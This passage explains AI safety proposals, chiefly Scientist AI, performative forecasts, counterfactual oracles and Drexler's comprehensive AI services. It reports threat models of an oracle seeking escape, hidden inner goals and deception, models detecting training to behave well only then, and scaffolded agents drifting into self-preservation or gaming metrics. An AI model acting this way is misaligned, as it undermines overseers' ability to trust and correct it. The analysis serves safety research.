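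Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it guards, since otherwise the agent might find a harmful action that the guardrail fails to recognise. Using Scientist AI to supervise the best agents would therefore require a predictor that matches their capability. *AI Safety* recommends adding checks that are partly independent of the predictor, which would help if the predictor became less capable than the agents.

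### Computing power and safety

Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer as developers use more computing power. Training a predictor has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power should bring the network closer to it. A shortage of real examples need not limit the inference machine, because it can train on cases generated by the world model. They expect agents trained with rewards to become less safe, because more computing power can help an agent find ways to get a high reward without doing what its designers intended.

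The guarantee is asymptotic. It describes what happens as computing power grows without limit, and doesn't give the error of any particular network. A network could also become more accurate on average while remaining badly wrong about a few rare questions, and questions about unprecedented disasters are likely to be rare.

Another difficulty is finding all the probable theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, which shows the height of one place at a time. Height represents a theory's probability. A network can guess where other mountains might be, but it can't be sure it has found them all without visiting every place. If it misses the theory under which an action is dangerous, its risk estimate will leave that theory out. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed, so that it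 at least doesn't miss those.

Even perfect training would only produce the right probabilities for the available data, so more computing power may not reveal a new kind of hazard if nothing in the data hints at it. Limited computing power also affects which theories a real system uses. For large molecules, the system would favour the approximations of chemistry over the equations of quantum physics, which take too long to solve. Human scientists sensibly do the same, but it means that the weights the system gives to theories will differ from the simple formula.

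As of 2025, researchers had used these methods to generate theories only in particular fields, and only theories short enough for a network much smaller than those of the leading AI systems. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had explored this kind of probabilistic inference at the scale of the leading systems. They therefore planned a simpler short-term guardrail, made by adapting an existing language model to produce explanations and estimate risk. It would be less reliable, because such a model has already learned to imitate people.

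### The 2026 safety argument

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a more formal version of the design. They call the trained network the Predictor. Its training text first goes through a process called contextualisation, which records direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. It records almost everything else as something someone said, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards is recorded as a claim the society made in 2025, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with language models, which first learn to predict the next words of a text, whereas the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

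A second component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help answer a question, much as a mathematician might sketch the steps of a proof. The Predictor assigns a probability to each statement. When the Explainer deals with a record of someone's claim, it must include the claim being true as one possible cause of that record. This gives the Predictor practice at judging facts in subjects where almost all the data are people's opinions. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe this arrangement as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. The Explainer can make creative suggestions, but it does not decide whether they are right.

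The rest of the system is a scaffold, software that uses the guardrail to decide whether to release an answer. The Predictor's probabilities can affect the world only through the scaffold. If a task requires pursuing a goal, the goal goes into the scaffold, where people can read it.

The paper also makes the rule against rewards from the world more precise by requiring training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. The rule applies to choices made after training as well as to the training score. If a company trains ten versions on the same fixed data, tries them out on customers and keeps the one that leads to the most sales, it breaks the rule because it has selected a Predictor for its effects. The company may record what happened and include the records in the data for a later Predictor,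 as long as it treats them like any other observations.

Consequence-invariant training has a mathematical symmetry. If future outcomes that are equally probable in advance were swapped, such as heads and tails in every future coin toss, the training would treat the swapped Predictor exactly as it treated the original. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues illustrate the effect with a point that starts at zero and moves left or right along a line at random, where published forecasts can nudge it. A Predictor with the same symmetry could not steer the point towards +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour would be steering it towards −5. It could still steer the point towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out many goals but not all of them. The researchers require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will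 almost certainly make asymmetric errors.

The main result is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of that event by more than an agreed amount, compared with releasing no predictions at all. At every step of training:

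P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

The paper groups randomly initialised Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their predictions are from the correct probabilities. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the greatest factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction of a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

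Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If one percent of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They argue that C is also small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that would lead it towards dangerous Predictors.

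The proof takes only a few lines, and the result is only as strong as the argument that C and R are small. Nobody can calculate either directly in practice. The figure of 10^−20,000 illustrates the reasoning but is not an estimate for a real system. The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and a single false belief could cause many of them at once, as in the earlier calculation with 20 moves. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors coincide with changes that hardly affect the training loss. This is less likely if training gives enough weight to questions about safety, as the theorem requires, because errors on those questions then increase the loss.

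The value of C is also hard to judge because training can make very rare properties common. It turns a random network into one with abilities that almost no random network has. C compares only Predictors with a similar loss, so it excludes the part of this change that comes from greater accuracy. But random networks with a very low loss are so rare that researchers could not find enough of them by ordinary sampling to measure the dangerous fraction.

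The paper offers a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the correct probabilities, and the system becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the exact probabilities. This result still assumes that such a guardrail would be safe over a long series of answers. It also does not cover Predictors from earlier in training, which are the ones people would use.

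LawZero's public account of the paper concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is a fair summary of the argument about goals the Predictor itself might have, because dangerous behaviour would require it to give inaccurate probabilities. The conclusion does not cover every risk, since an accurate Predictor would also be more useful to someone planning an attack.

A network might also learn things that it cannot put into words. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepted that the design does not fully solve this problem. He claimed only that people can trust the answers the system gives with high confidence, though its answers may leave out things it has learned. If the network has learned that an action is dangerous but this never affects its answers, a guardrail that relies on them will let the action through.

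### What LawZero has built and measured

LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (November 2026). By September 2026 it had also received 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments, The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components of Scientist AI at scale.

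Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero tested whether existing language models could detect changes to their own internal signals. They disturbed a model's signals at one sentence of its input, either by blocking some of them or by adding random noise, and then asked it multiple-choice questions, such as which sentence they had disturbed. The models came from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families and had between 8 and 32 billion parameters. All of them detected and located the disturbances easily, often with perfect accuracy.

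The models could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. One model, Qwen3-32B, could do this to some extent without examples, and did better when the disturbance was stronger. Its accuracy fell when the labels in the examples were swapped, which suggests that it already associated the right names with the two effects. Developers sometimes block signals in this way during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. An agent with hidden goals could then behave well only during training. The experiment is a reason to worry about relying on good behaviour during training, but it does not show whether Scientist AI would work.

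The July 2026 paper contains no results from a trained Predictor. It sets out what contextualisation has to achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. It also argues that a Predictor could keep all the information a language model uses to predict text, given the same data and computing power, but leaves testing this to future experiments. The plan is to train the Predictor from scratch, though Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest that adapting an existing language model with their method could provide earlier evidence of whether it improves safety and reasoning.

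They also propose tests for a finished system. Researchers could ask it whether a claim is true and whether someone would make that claim, and check that it distinguishes the two questions. They could rephrase or translate a question and see whether the probability changes. To test the safety theorem, they could train many Predictors separately, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that R is small, while finding none would be weaker evidence because the search might have missed them.

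## How goals could return to a predictive system

A system trained only to predict could still steer events. Its forecasts may change the outcomes they describe, and if a question has an impossible premise, no answer counts as wrong. Users can ask the system for plans, or run it inside software that acts on its answers. The network might also learn its own goals during training. Bengio and colleagues discuss all these possibilities in the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI and suggest safeguards, but they say more research is needed on how agency could emerge.

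### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default on a loan may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts of traffic, crime and share prices can also influence what they predict.

Suppose a government publishes an AI system's forecast of a fuel shortage. If the forecast is above 50 percent, drivers rush to fill their tanks, and the probability of a shortage rises to 80 percent. Otherwise they stay calm, and the probability is 20 percent. Forecasts of 80 percent and 20 percent are therefore both accurate, and each has an expected squared error, p(1 − p), of 0.16. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which of the two the system gives, yet the one it gives determines whether a shortage is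 likely.

A system without goals might give either answer by accident, but even a slight hidden preference would make it favor one. The accuracy of its forecasts would not reveal that preference. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which forecasts match the probabilities of the outcomes exactly but explain none of the variation in them.

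The problem gets worse if developers score the system's forecasts against what happens after publication. Suppose panic buying made a shortage 95 percent likely. An accurate high forecast would then have an expected squared error of 0.0475, compared with 0.16 for the low one. Training would favour the forecast that causes the shortage, because a nearly certain shortage is easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues warn that any system maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions might benefit from making the world more predictable.

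Such training can even favour inaccurate forecasts. A biased coin, adapted from an example by Perdomo and colleagues, shows how. Let q be the published probability of heads, and suppose the true probability depends on it:

P(heads) = 0.7 + 0.2 × (q − 0.5)

The only accurate forecast is 75 percent, with an expected squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83 percent raises the true probability to only 77 percent, so it is wrong by about 6 points. But its expected squared error is lower, about 0.183, because the coin has become more predictable. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never one that stays accurate after publication.

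Ordinary retraining has a different effect. Suppose the first model learns from tosses made before anyone published a forecast, when heads came up 70 percent of the time. Its developers publish 70 percent, record the new tosses, train a second model on them, and then repeat the process. The successive forecasts are 70, 74 and 74.8 percent, approaching the accurate value of 75. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this if small changes to a model have only small effects on outcomes and the way training measures error meets certain conditions.

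Retraining still leaves a problem when several forecasts are accurate. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate if published. Even if no model in the series has a goal, repeated retraining moves the forecast towards 90 percent if it starts slightly above 60, and towards 10 percent if it starts slightly below.

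An inspector should therefore ask how the developers used outcomes recorded after publication. Adding them to the training data for a new model is much safer than using them to score several models and keeping the best, because a model's score partly reflects its influence on events.

### Asking about a world where nobody reads the forecast

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a way to remove the choice between self-fulfilling answers from an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle wants to escape and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it.

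Their design, the counterfactual oracle, uses software that occasionally hides an answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the software shuts the oracle down without a reward before anyone reads the answer. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if its answer stayed hidden. In the fuel example, drivers who see no forecast stay calm, so the only correct answer is 20 percent.

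But this counterfactual answer may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones.

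The design also works only for questions whose answers software can check. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be willing to test it even when they can't see the oracle's answer. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer disappears, because the first oracle might predict a world influenced by the second.

Bengio and colleagues propose asking Scientist AI for the probability of an event, with the question stating the assumption that the answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. Another copy of the system then estimates whether releasing the answer would cause harm. This method requires no rewards, but it relies on the system interpreting the assumption correctly, which is hard to check because people read nearly all of its answers.

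Sometimes no single published forecast can be accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50 percent, and distancing prevents them. A high forecast therefore leads to few infections and a low one leads to many, so both are wrong. The solution is to publish two forecasts, one of many infections without distancing and one of few infections with it. Both are correct whatever the government does, as long as the forecasts affect infections only through the decision about distancing.

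In their 2026 version, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues treat publication as an action whose effects the Predictor can estimate. Before publishing a value q, the scaffold asks for the probability of the event if it publishes q, and looks for a value that satisfies:

q = P(event | publish q)

In the fuel example, 20 and 80 percent both pass. The scaffold chooses between them using written criteria, such as the lower risk of harm. If no value passes, it can pick the one that comes closest. This takes the choice away from the Predictor, but the whole system still chooses between a likely shortage and a calm week. Few people would object to a rule that prefers the calm week, but it would be much harder to write a rule for election forecasts that everyone accepted. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests reporting a set of values instead of one number, and includes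 a version that treats all the self-fulfilling values even-handedly.

To detect the problem, an inspector can compare each published forecast with the forecast for a world in which nobody reads it. If the two are as far apart as 80 and 20 percent, publication itself has a large effect, and the inspector should find out what determined the published value.

### Questions with impossible or unlikely premises

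Training doesn't settle the answer to a question with a contradictory premise, and Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden goal could use this freedom to influence people. Premises that are merely very unlikely cause a similar problem, because a conditional probability is a ratio:

P(event | premise) = P(event and premise) / P(premise)

Suppose the premise has a probability of ten in a trillion, and the event and premise together have a probability of two in a trillion. The correct probability of the event given the premise is then 20 percent. If the system overestimates the joint probability by five in a trillion, its answer becomes 70 percent. Training on ordinary questions would hardly penalise such a small error.

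An unlikely premise can also cause an accurate predictor to produce dangerous text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) considers asking a language model to continue a document that contains a full solution to the problem of making AI safe. Hardly anyone could write such a document today, so the model might infer that it came from something strange, such as a malicious superintelligence that had tricked people. Suppose the probability of a human breakthrough is one in a billion and that of a deceptive AI author is ten in a billion. Given the document, the probability of the AI author is about 91 percent, so the model would mostly predict what a deceptive AI would write, even if the model had no goal of its own.

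Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking a model to predict the work of people in a world without advanced AI. They consider it highly unsafe to ask a model to predict itself or another AI system. They found that small changes in a prompt can alter what a model appears to be predicting. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", a version of GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, as if the document came from a research organisation, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. A related model often judged news articles fake when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates.

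These results matter for the safeguard against self-fulfilling forecasts, because the assumption that nobody will read an answer can be very unlikely. If millions of people use a system, an unread answer may be almost impossible given its training data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. The counterfactual oracle avoids it by actually hiding some answers. If software hides one in a thousand, the assumption has a probability of 0.1 percent, which is small but easy to work with.

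The main check is that software estimates the probability of the premise before releasing an answer, and rejects the question if that probability is too low. An inspector could also reword an unlikely question to ask for the probability of the opposite event. The two probabilities should add up to 100 percent, and a large discrepancy would suggest that training has not settled the answer.

### Requests for plans

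Bengio and colleagues accept that asking Scientist AI for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even if developers never train it with rewards. Picking plans because they are likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward. A goal from the user and a search for plans to achieve it are together enough for goal-directedness.

For example, suppose a hospital asks for the plan most likely to shorten its waiting list, and software has the predictor evaluate 100,000 candidates. The best honest plan has a 70 percent chance of shortening the list. One in 10,000 plans would delete patients from the list without treating them, which has a 99 percent chance of shortening it. The candidates will include about ten of these dishonest plans, and one of them will almost certainly rank first. This can happen even if all the predictor's probabilities are correct, because the hospital asked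 for a shorter list when it wanted patients to get treatment sooner.

A guardrail could screen the plans, but the more harmful plans the software submits, the more likely the guardrail is to approve one by mistake. If it wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful plans, and the software submits 5,000 harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99 percent, assuming the mistakes are independent. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, by Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that simple rules are especially easy to get around. For instance, a ban on false statements still allows misleading people by leaving things out. A ban on manipulation would work better, but it has to refer to an outcome, such as whether a person's beliefs become less accurate.

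Even a request for an informative experiment could go wrong if the easiest way to get the desired data were to tamper with its source. Bengio and colleagues suggest prohibiting experiments that involve tampering. They also suggest that the system treat its own computations as outside the world it is asked about, so that it does not produce plans to alter its own code.

Asking "What would happen if we did this?" carries less of this risk than asking "What should we do to make this happen?", because a person has already chosen the action. For the second kind of question, an inspector should find out how many plans the software compares, how it ranks them, and whether it revises and resubmits plans that the guardrail rejected.

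### Software that turns a predictor into an agent

A short program can turn a predictor into an agent. At each step, a scaffold lists the available actions and asks the predictor how likely the goal is after each one. It then carries out:

next action = the action a that maximises P(goal | history, a)

The scaffold adds the result to the history and repeats the process. Suppose the goal is for the shipping company described earlier to have low costs in five years. The predictor answers each question separately and keeps no memory of it, but the scaffold stores the goal and the history. Together they observe, plan and act for five years.

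This combination can also acquire instrumental goals. If the company's costs would be lower with the system still running, an accurate predictor will give higher probabilities to actions that keep it running, and the scaffold will choose them, even if neither the predictor nor the program's author has any interest in the system's survival. A more accurate predictor makes the agent more dangerous in this respect.

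When people want a system without agency, Bengio and colleagues advise against feeding answers and new observations back into later questions. The 2026 design allows goals in the scaffold, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say the whole system may then be agentic even though the Predictor is not. Their safety results do not cover agentic scaffolds or several Predictors interacting, so a developer can't use those results to show that such a system is safe.

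The design allows the Predictor to use tools, such as a database search or a simulation, if this makes its answer to the current question more accurate. Retrieved documents must first go through contextualisation, which separates claims from facts. If another trained component chooses the tools, developers must judge that component by whether it improves accuracy, not by its effects on the world. Training the Predictor on the consequences of its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to remove.

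Memory can also return without anyone planning it, if someone saves the system's answers and includes them in later questions. If each answer is a 16-bit number, a thousand answers can carry 2,000 bytes, about a page of text. Bengio and colleagues consider the possibility of a hidden agent working out its situation from clues in a question, and recommend that questions leave out any reference to the system itself. An inspector should trace everything that passes from one question to the next, including logs, saved files, search results and earlier answers that users paste in.

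### Goals learned during training

Goals could also arise without help from users or scaffolds, for example if the theories in Scientist AI's world model contained hidden instructions as well as explanations of the data. Bengio and colleagues consider this unlikely because the prior favours short theories, and a plan for taking control would make a theory much longer. The instructions would probably also make the theory's predictions worse and use up scarce computing power.

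This is a good argument against hidden instructions that contribute nothing to prediction, but it is weaker if the instructions come with even a slightly better explanation of the data. Over a million observations, an average improvement of 0.00001 bits per observation cancels the prior's penalty for ten extra bits of instructions.

Accurate theories also have to describe agents, because the world contains them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues point out that a system can consider the theory that a malicious agent is at work without being such an agent itself. If the evidence supported that theory, an honest system would estimate a higher probability of harm, and the guardrail would become more cautious.

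A harder problem is that the neural network only approximates the theories and might contain an inner optimiser, a search process with its own objective. Such a network could give accurate answers until an inaccurate one served that objective, and there need not be any sign of this in the written theories.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that a dangerous inner optimiser would either appear in the system's explanations or have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors about risk. Since a network may contain information that it cannot express in words, this reply depends on the same unproven claims about rarity as their theorem.

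One proposed test of whether training favours dangerous networks uses a harmless behaviour as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Researchers would compare networks of similar accuracy and check whether information available to the training process, such as the size of its adjustments, predicts which networks show the behaviour. If it does, training could make dangerous networks more common even though nobody rewards dangerous behaviour.

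Hubinger and colleagues think that training on text alone is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and they hope that tools for examining a network's internals can address the remaining doubt. An honest predictor and a deceptive agent would both give good answers to ordinary questions, so an inspector would need access to the network and its training records to tell them apart.

### Whether difficult work requires goals

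The safeguards would matter much less if a system had to develop goals to do the most valuable work. Barnett and Gillen argue that this is true of science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. Nobody knows which actions such work requires, so people can't list them for the system and can only describe the result they want.

Such a project would also meet many unforeseen obstacles. An experiment might give confusing data, a supplier might deliver bad steel, or the mathematics might require a method that did not exist yet. A system could not store a response to every obstacle in advance, so it would have to keep track of the desired result and work out a new way to reach it each time, which is goal-directed behaviour. Barnett and Gillen add that the system would need to learn new facts and skills along the way, and that this would be much slower if people had to direct all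 of it.

They define a goal about outcomes using mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(early actions; success | later state of the world) ≈ 0

In other words, for someone who knows the outcome, knowing what the system did doesn't help in judging whether it succeeded. Curing a patient is such a goal, but never telling a lie is not, because success depends on the actions themselves. Barnett and Gillen claim only that capable systems would behave approximately as if they had such goals, and they allow for additional rules. They also think AI systems could do easier work, such as writing fairly simple programs, capably and safely.

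The opposing argument is that agency consists of particular abilities, such as comparing long plans and sticking to the best one, and that a system develops them only if training selects for them. The human visual system does complex and useful work without pursuing goals of its own. Similarly, a model trained to answer questions might never develop these abilities, even if it learned to answer questions that no person can. The argument also implies that training in competitive or open-ended environments would probably produce agency, because systems that plan ahead do better there.

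The method described earlier for choosing experiments fits the opposing argument, because Scientist AI only estimates how informative each experiment would be, and people carry out the experiments. To avoid checking every possible experiment, Bengio and colleagues would train a network to generate informative ones more often than uninformative ones. They also suggest that specialised systems could do much of this work, since most research concerns a single field.

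This could be very useful, but a system that ranked each experiment by its immediate information would overlook steps that only help later. Building a new microscope, for example, might reveal nothing about the theories but make a decisive experiment possible a year later. If the system ranked whole sequences of steps instead, it would be making long-term plans, with the dangers described above. Researchers could decide to build the microscope themselves, as long as they recognised its value.

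The dispute therefore depends partly on how much of the work people can keep. Barnett and Gillen are concerned with AI systems that would make research about 30 times faster, which means doing about 97 percent of the work. If people kept 20 percent of it and worked no faster than before, research could speed up at most fivefold, even if the AI did its share instantly. A fivefold speedup would still be enormous, and a predictor might achieve it with people making the plans, but a thirtyfold speedup would leave them little time to choose each step.

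The dispute also depends on which system is supposed to lack goals. Any team that cures cancer pursues a goal, whether it consists of people, software or both. Barnett and Gillen have a strong case that the team as a whole must respond to obstacles in order to reach its goal. But people or a scaffold could supply that goal, so a predictor used by the team need not have that goal itself. The more of this work a scaffold does without people, the less protection the predictor's lack of goals provides.

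Finally, predicting science well may require a network to learn to plan. To predict a good engineer's next design, for example, a network might have to search for designs that work. A network could plan well without having preferences about the world, so the opposing argument could still be right. But the network would already have much of what an agent needs, and a small change might be enough to direct it towards a goal.

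### Experiments on predictive models

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) provides some evidence about that machinery. The researchers trained networks to predict the next action and observation in records of expert agents, which moved between coloured locations in a set order while avoiding walls and ignoring other locations. The records contained no rewards or descriptions of the agents' goals.

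The networks nevertheless developed internal signals for longer stretches of behaviour, such as travelling to a particular location, and the researchers could control these signals with simple mathematical operations. They added a controller that used the signals and trained it with rewards on longer tasks that involved visiting the locations in new orders. The original networks had learned about other agents' goals, which is different from having goals, but the experiment suggests that a predictor trained on agents can contain parts that are ready to use in building an agent.

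*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested how a language model's first stage of training, in which it only predicts text, affects its later behaviour. The researchers varied how much of the text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Text about AI increased harmful behaviour when the prompt was "You are an AI assistant". The effect persisted after further training on example answers and then on comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had seen extra positive text about AI behaved better than models that had received only this later training.

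A prompt like this requires a model to predict an AI system's behavior, which Hubinger and colleagues consider highly unsafe. The results show that learning to predict text can give a model lasting tendencies, but a tendency to imitate a badly behaved assistant is not necessarily a goal that the model pursues across different situations. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid such imitation by treating stories about AI as things that people wrote. The experiment supports the reason for this safeguard, but it used ordinary language models, so it did not test whether the safeguard works.

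### Measuring goal-directedness

Counting how often a system completes a task is a poor measure of its goal-directedness, because a system may fail through lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead measured how fully models used the skills they had. Their formula is:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of skills − random score)

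A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that makes full use of its skills scores 1, even if those skills are modest.

In one task, models had to choose two blocks from a set of three, four or five and build the tallest possible tower. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the models could measure the blocks as often as they liked. Each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent, so repeated measurements gave a better estimate. The researchers separately tested how well each model could estimate a block's height, then used simulations to work out how tall its towers should be given that skill. For example, if random towers average 15 centimetres, a model's skills should allow 17, and its actual towers average 16.5, its goal-directedness is 0.75, because it achieved 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres of improvement.

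In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions, the software replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and ran each one 30 times on every task with each number of blocks.

Most of the models did not fully use their skills. They could estimate heights fairly well when that was the whole task, but they often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, and on some tasks the researchers could not rule out that these two were using their skills fully. Encouraging the models to try harder in the prompt helped only a little. The tests took place in March and April 2025, so they provide little evidence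 about the much more capable agents of late 2026.

All eight models were also trained further after learning to predict text, so the results do not show how goal-directed a pure predictor would be. More importantly, the formula measures effort towards a goal that the researchers assigned. A model with a hidden goal of its own might put little effort into stacking blocks and get a low score, so a low score does not show that a model has no goals.

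Self-fulfilling forecasts could provide a more direct test. Researchers could write 200 questions that each have two accurate answers, like the one about the fuel shortage, and decide at random whether the higher or lower forecast leads to a particular outcome, such as the system getting more computing power. A system with no preference about that outcome should choose the forecast that leads to it about 100 times, and would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it 130 times or more. A result near 100 would be weaker evidence, because a system that recognised the test could hide its preference.

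## Dividing general ability among bounded services

Scientist AI would put general ability into one system without giving it goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) instead proposed dividing that ability among many services. In this model, called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), the services together could do any task, at a superhuman level if necessary, but each would do a limited job and then stop.

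CAIS keeps both generality and capability. It also keeps some goals, because a service that drives a car to an address is working towards one. It only avoids combining general ability with lasting goals in a single system. But several AI systems might take over together, so CAIS prevents a takeover only if the collection of services as a whole also lacks lasting goals of its own.

### Services that build services

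An AI service delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Its client can be a person or another program. In Drexler's main example, a translation service receives a text, returns it in another language and has nothing left to do. Developers need not limit what it knows, since deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would improve its translations. If they optimise it for quality and efficiency, it should use all its knowledge and computing power for translating, because any other use would be wasteful.

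A fixed set of services would fail whenever someone needed a task done that no developer had foreseen. Drexler deals with this by treating the development of new services as another service. He assumes that AI will gradually become able to do every human task, including the tasks that make up AI research, such as inventing training methods, writing tests and searching for better network designs. By 2017, researchers were using AI to find network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define the range of options to search.

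A collection that can develop a service for any new task has general intelligence in Drexler's sense, even if none of its members does. The services that develop other services can also develop one another. For example, a service that designs training methods can help improve one that tests software, which can then test the next version of the design service. AI research could become extremely fast in this way, without the self-rewriting system that many people had imagined would drive such an acceleration.

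Drexler also separates learning from performance. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. Learning and performance are easy to separate in software, because each released version can stay fixed while its developers collect data from all the copies in use and train the next version. A maker of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day, even though the individual cars don't learn as they drive.

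Eric Drexler presented Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) both as a description of how AI was already developing and as a recommendation. If services could do everything a general agent could, developers would have little reason to build the agent, so they would tend to take the safer course anyway.

### How services could develop a drug

Drexler argues that different AI systems could automate and coordinate the many tasks of biomedical research without anyone having to define human welfare for them. In a hypothetical case, a company wants a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. It could divide the work like this:

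| Service | Receives | Returns | Stops | What people choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target search | Published studies and patient data | Proteins that may cause the scarring, with the evidence for each | After one ranked list | Which protein the drug should act on |
| Molecule design | The protein's structure and limits on dose and cost | Candidate molecules | At 200 molecules or when its computing budget runs out | Whether to pay for another round |
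| Criticism | The candidates, without the designer's arguments for them | Likely side effects and mistakes | After one report on each molecule | Which 20 molecules to make |
| Laboratory work | The 20 molecules and a list of tests | Measurements | When it has done the tests | Whether any molecule is fit to try in people |
| Trial planning | The measurements and the law on trials | Five plans, with costs and risks | After the fifth plan | Which plan to use, if the regulator agrees |
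| Trial monitoring | Patients' results | Weekly reports and warnings | On the last day of the trial | Whether to end the trial early |

If no existing service could predict whether a molecule would itself scar the lungs, the company would request a new one. Development services would interpret the request, prompt the company for an acceptable error rate, suggest designs, train several versions and test them. The company would pick a version, which would stay the same until its developers replaced it.

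A single agent assigned to reduce deaths from lung disease would do much of the same work, but it could also benefit from hiding a bad trial result, influencing the regulator or staying in operation for 20 years. The molecule design service gains nothing from any of this if its developers judge it only on the molecules it delivers this week. If they instead rewarded it whenever one of its molecules became an approved drug, they would be training it to get drugs approved, and misleading the critics might help with that.

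Drexler makes a similar distinction for advice. An adviser optimised for results has a reason to manipulate its client into accepting its advice, while an adviser optimised for what would happen if the client accepted has no such reason. Suppose a thorough trial plan has a 90 percent chance of giving a clear answer, but it looks expensive, so the company would accept it only half the time. A cheaper plan has a 60 percent chance, and the company would accept it 95 percent of the time. If a rejected plan achieves nothing, the overall chances of a clear answer are:

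thorough plan: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

cheaper plan: 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57

An adviser optimised for results would recommend the cheaper plan or make the thorough one more persuasive. An adviser that compares only the 90 and 60 percent figures would recommend the thorough plan and leave the decision to the company. Drexler warns that competition may still favour advisers whose messages appeal for the wrong reasons, because clients choose which advisers to pay.

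The model works only if the people in the last column of the table make real decisions. Drexler expects companies and armies to hand over decisions where speed is vital, such as how to react in the middle of a fight. He thinks they have much less reason to hand over strategy, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can judge the advice they get. Choosing which protein to target is one of these slower decisions. But a company whose rivals let software choose might see even a week's delay as a serious disadvantage.

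### Why bounded services would struggle to take over

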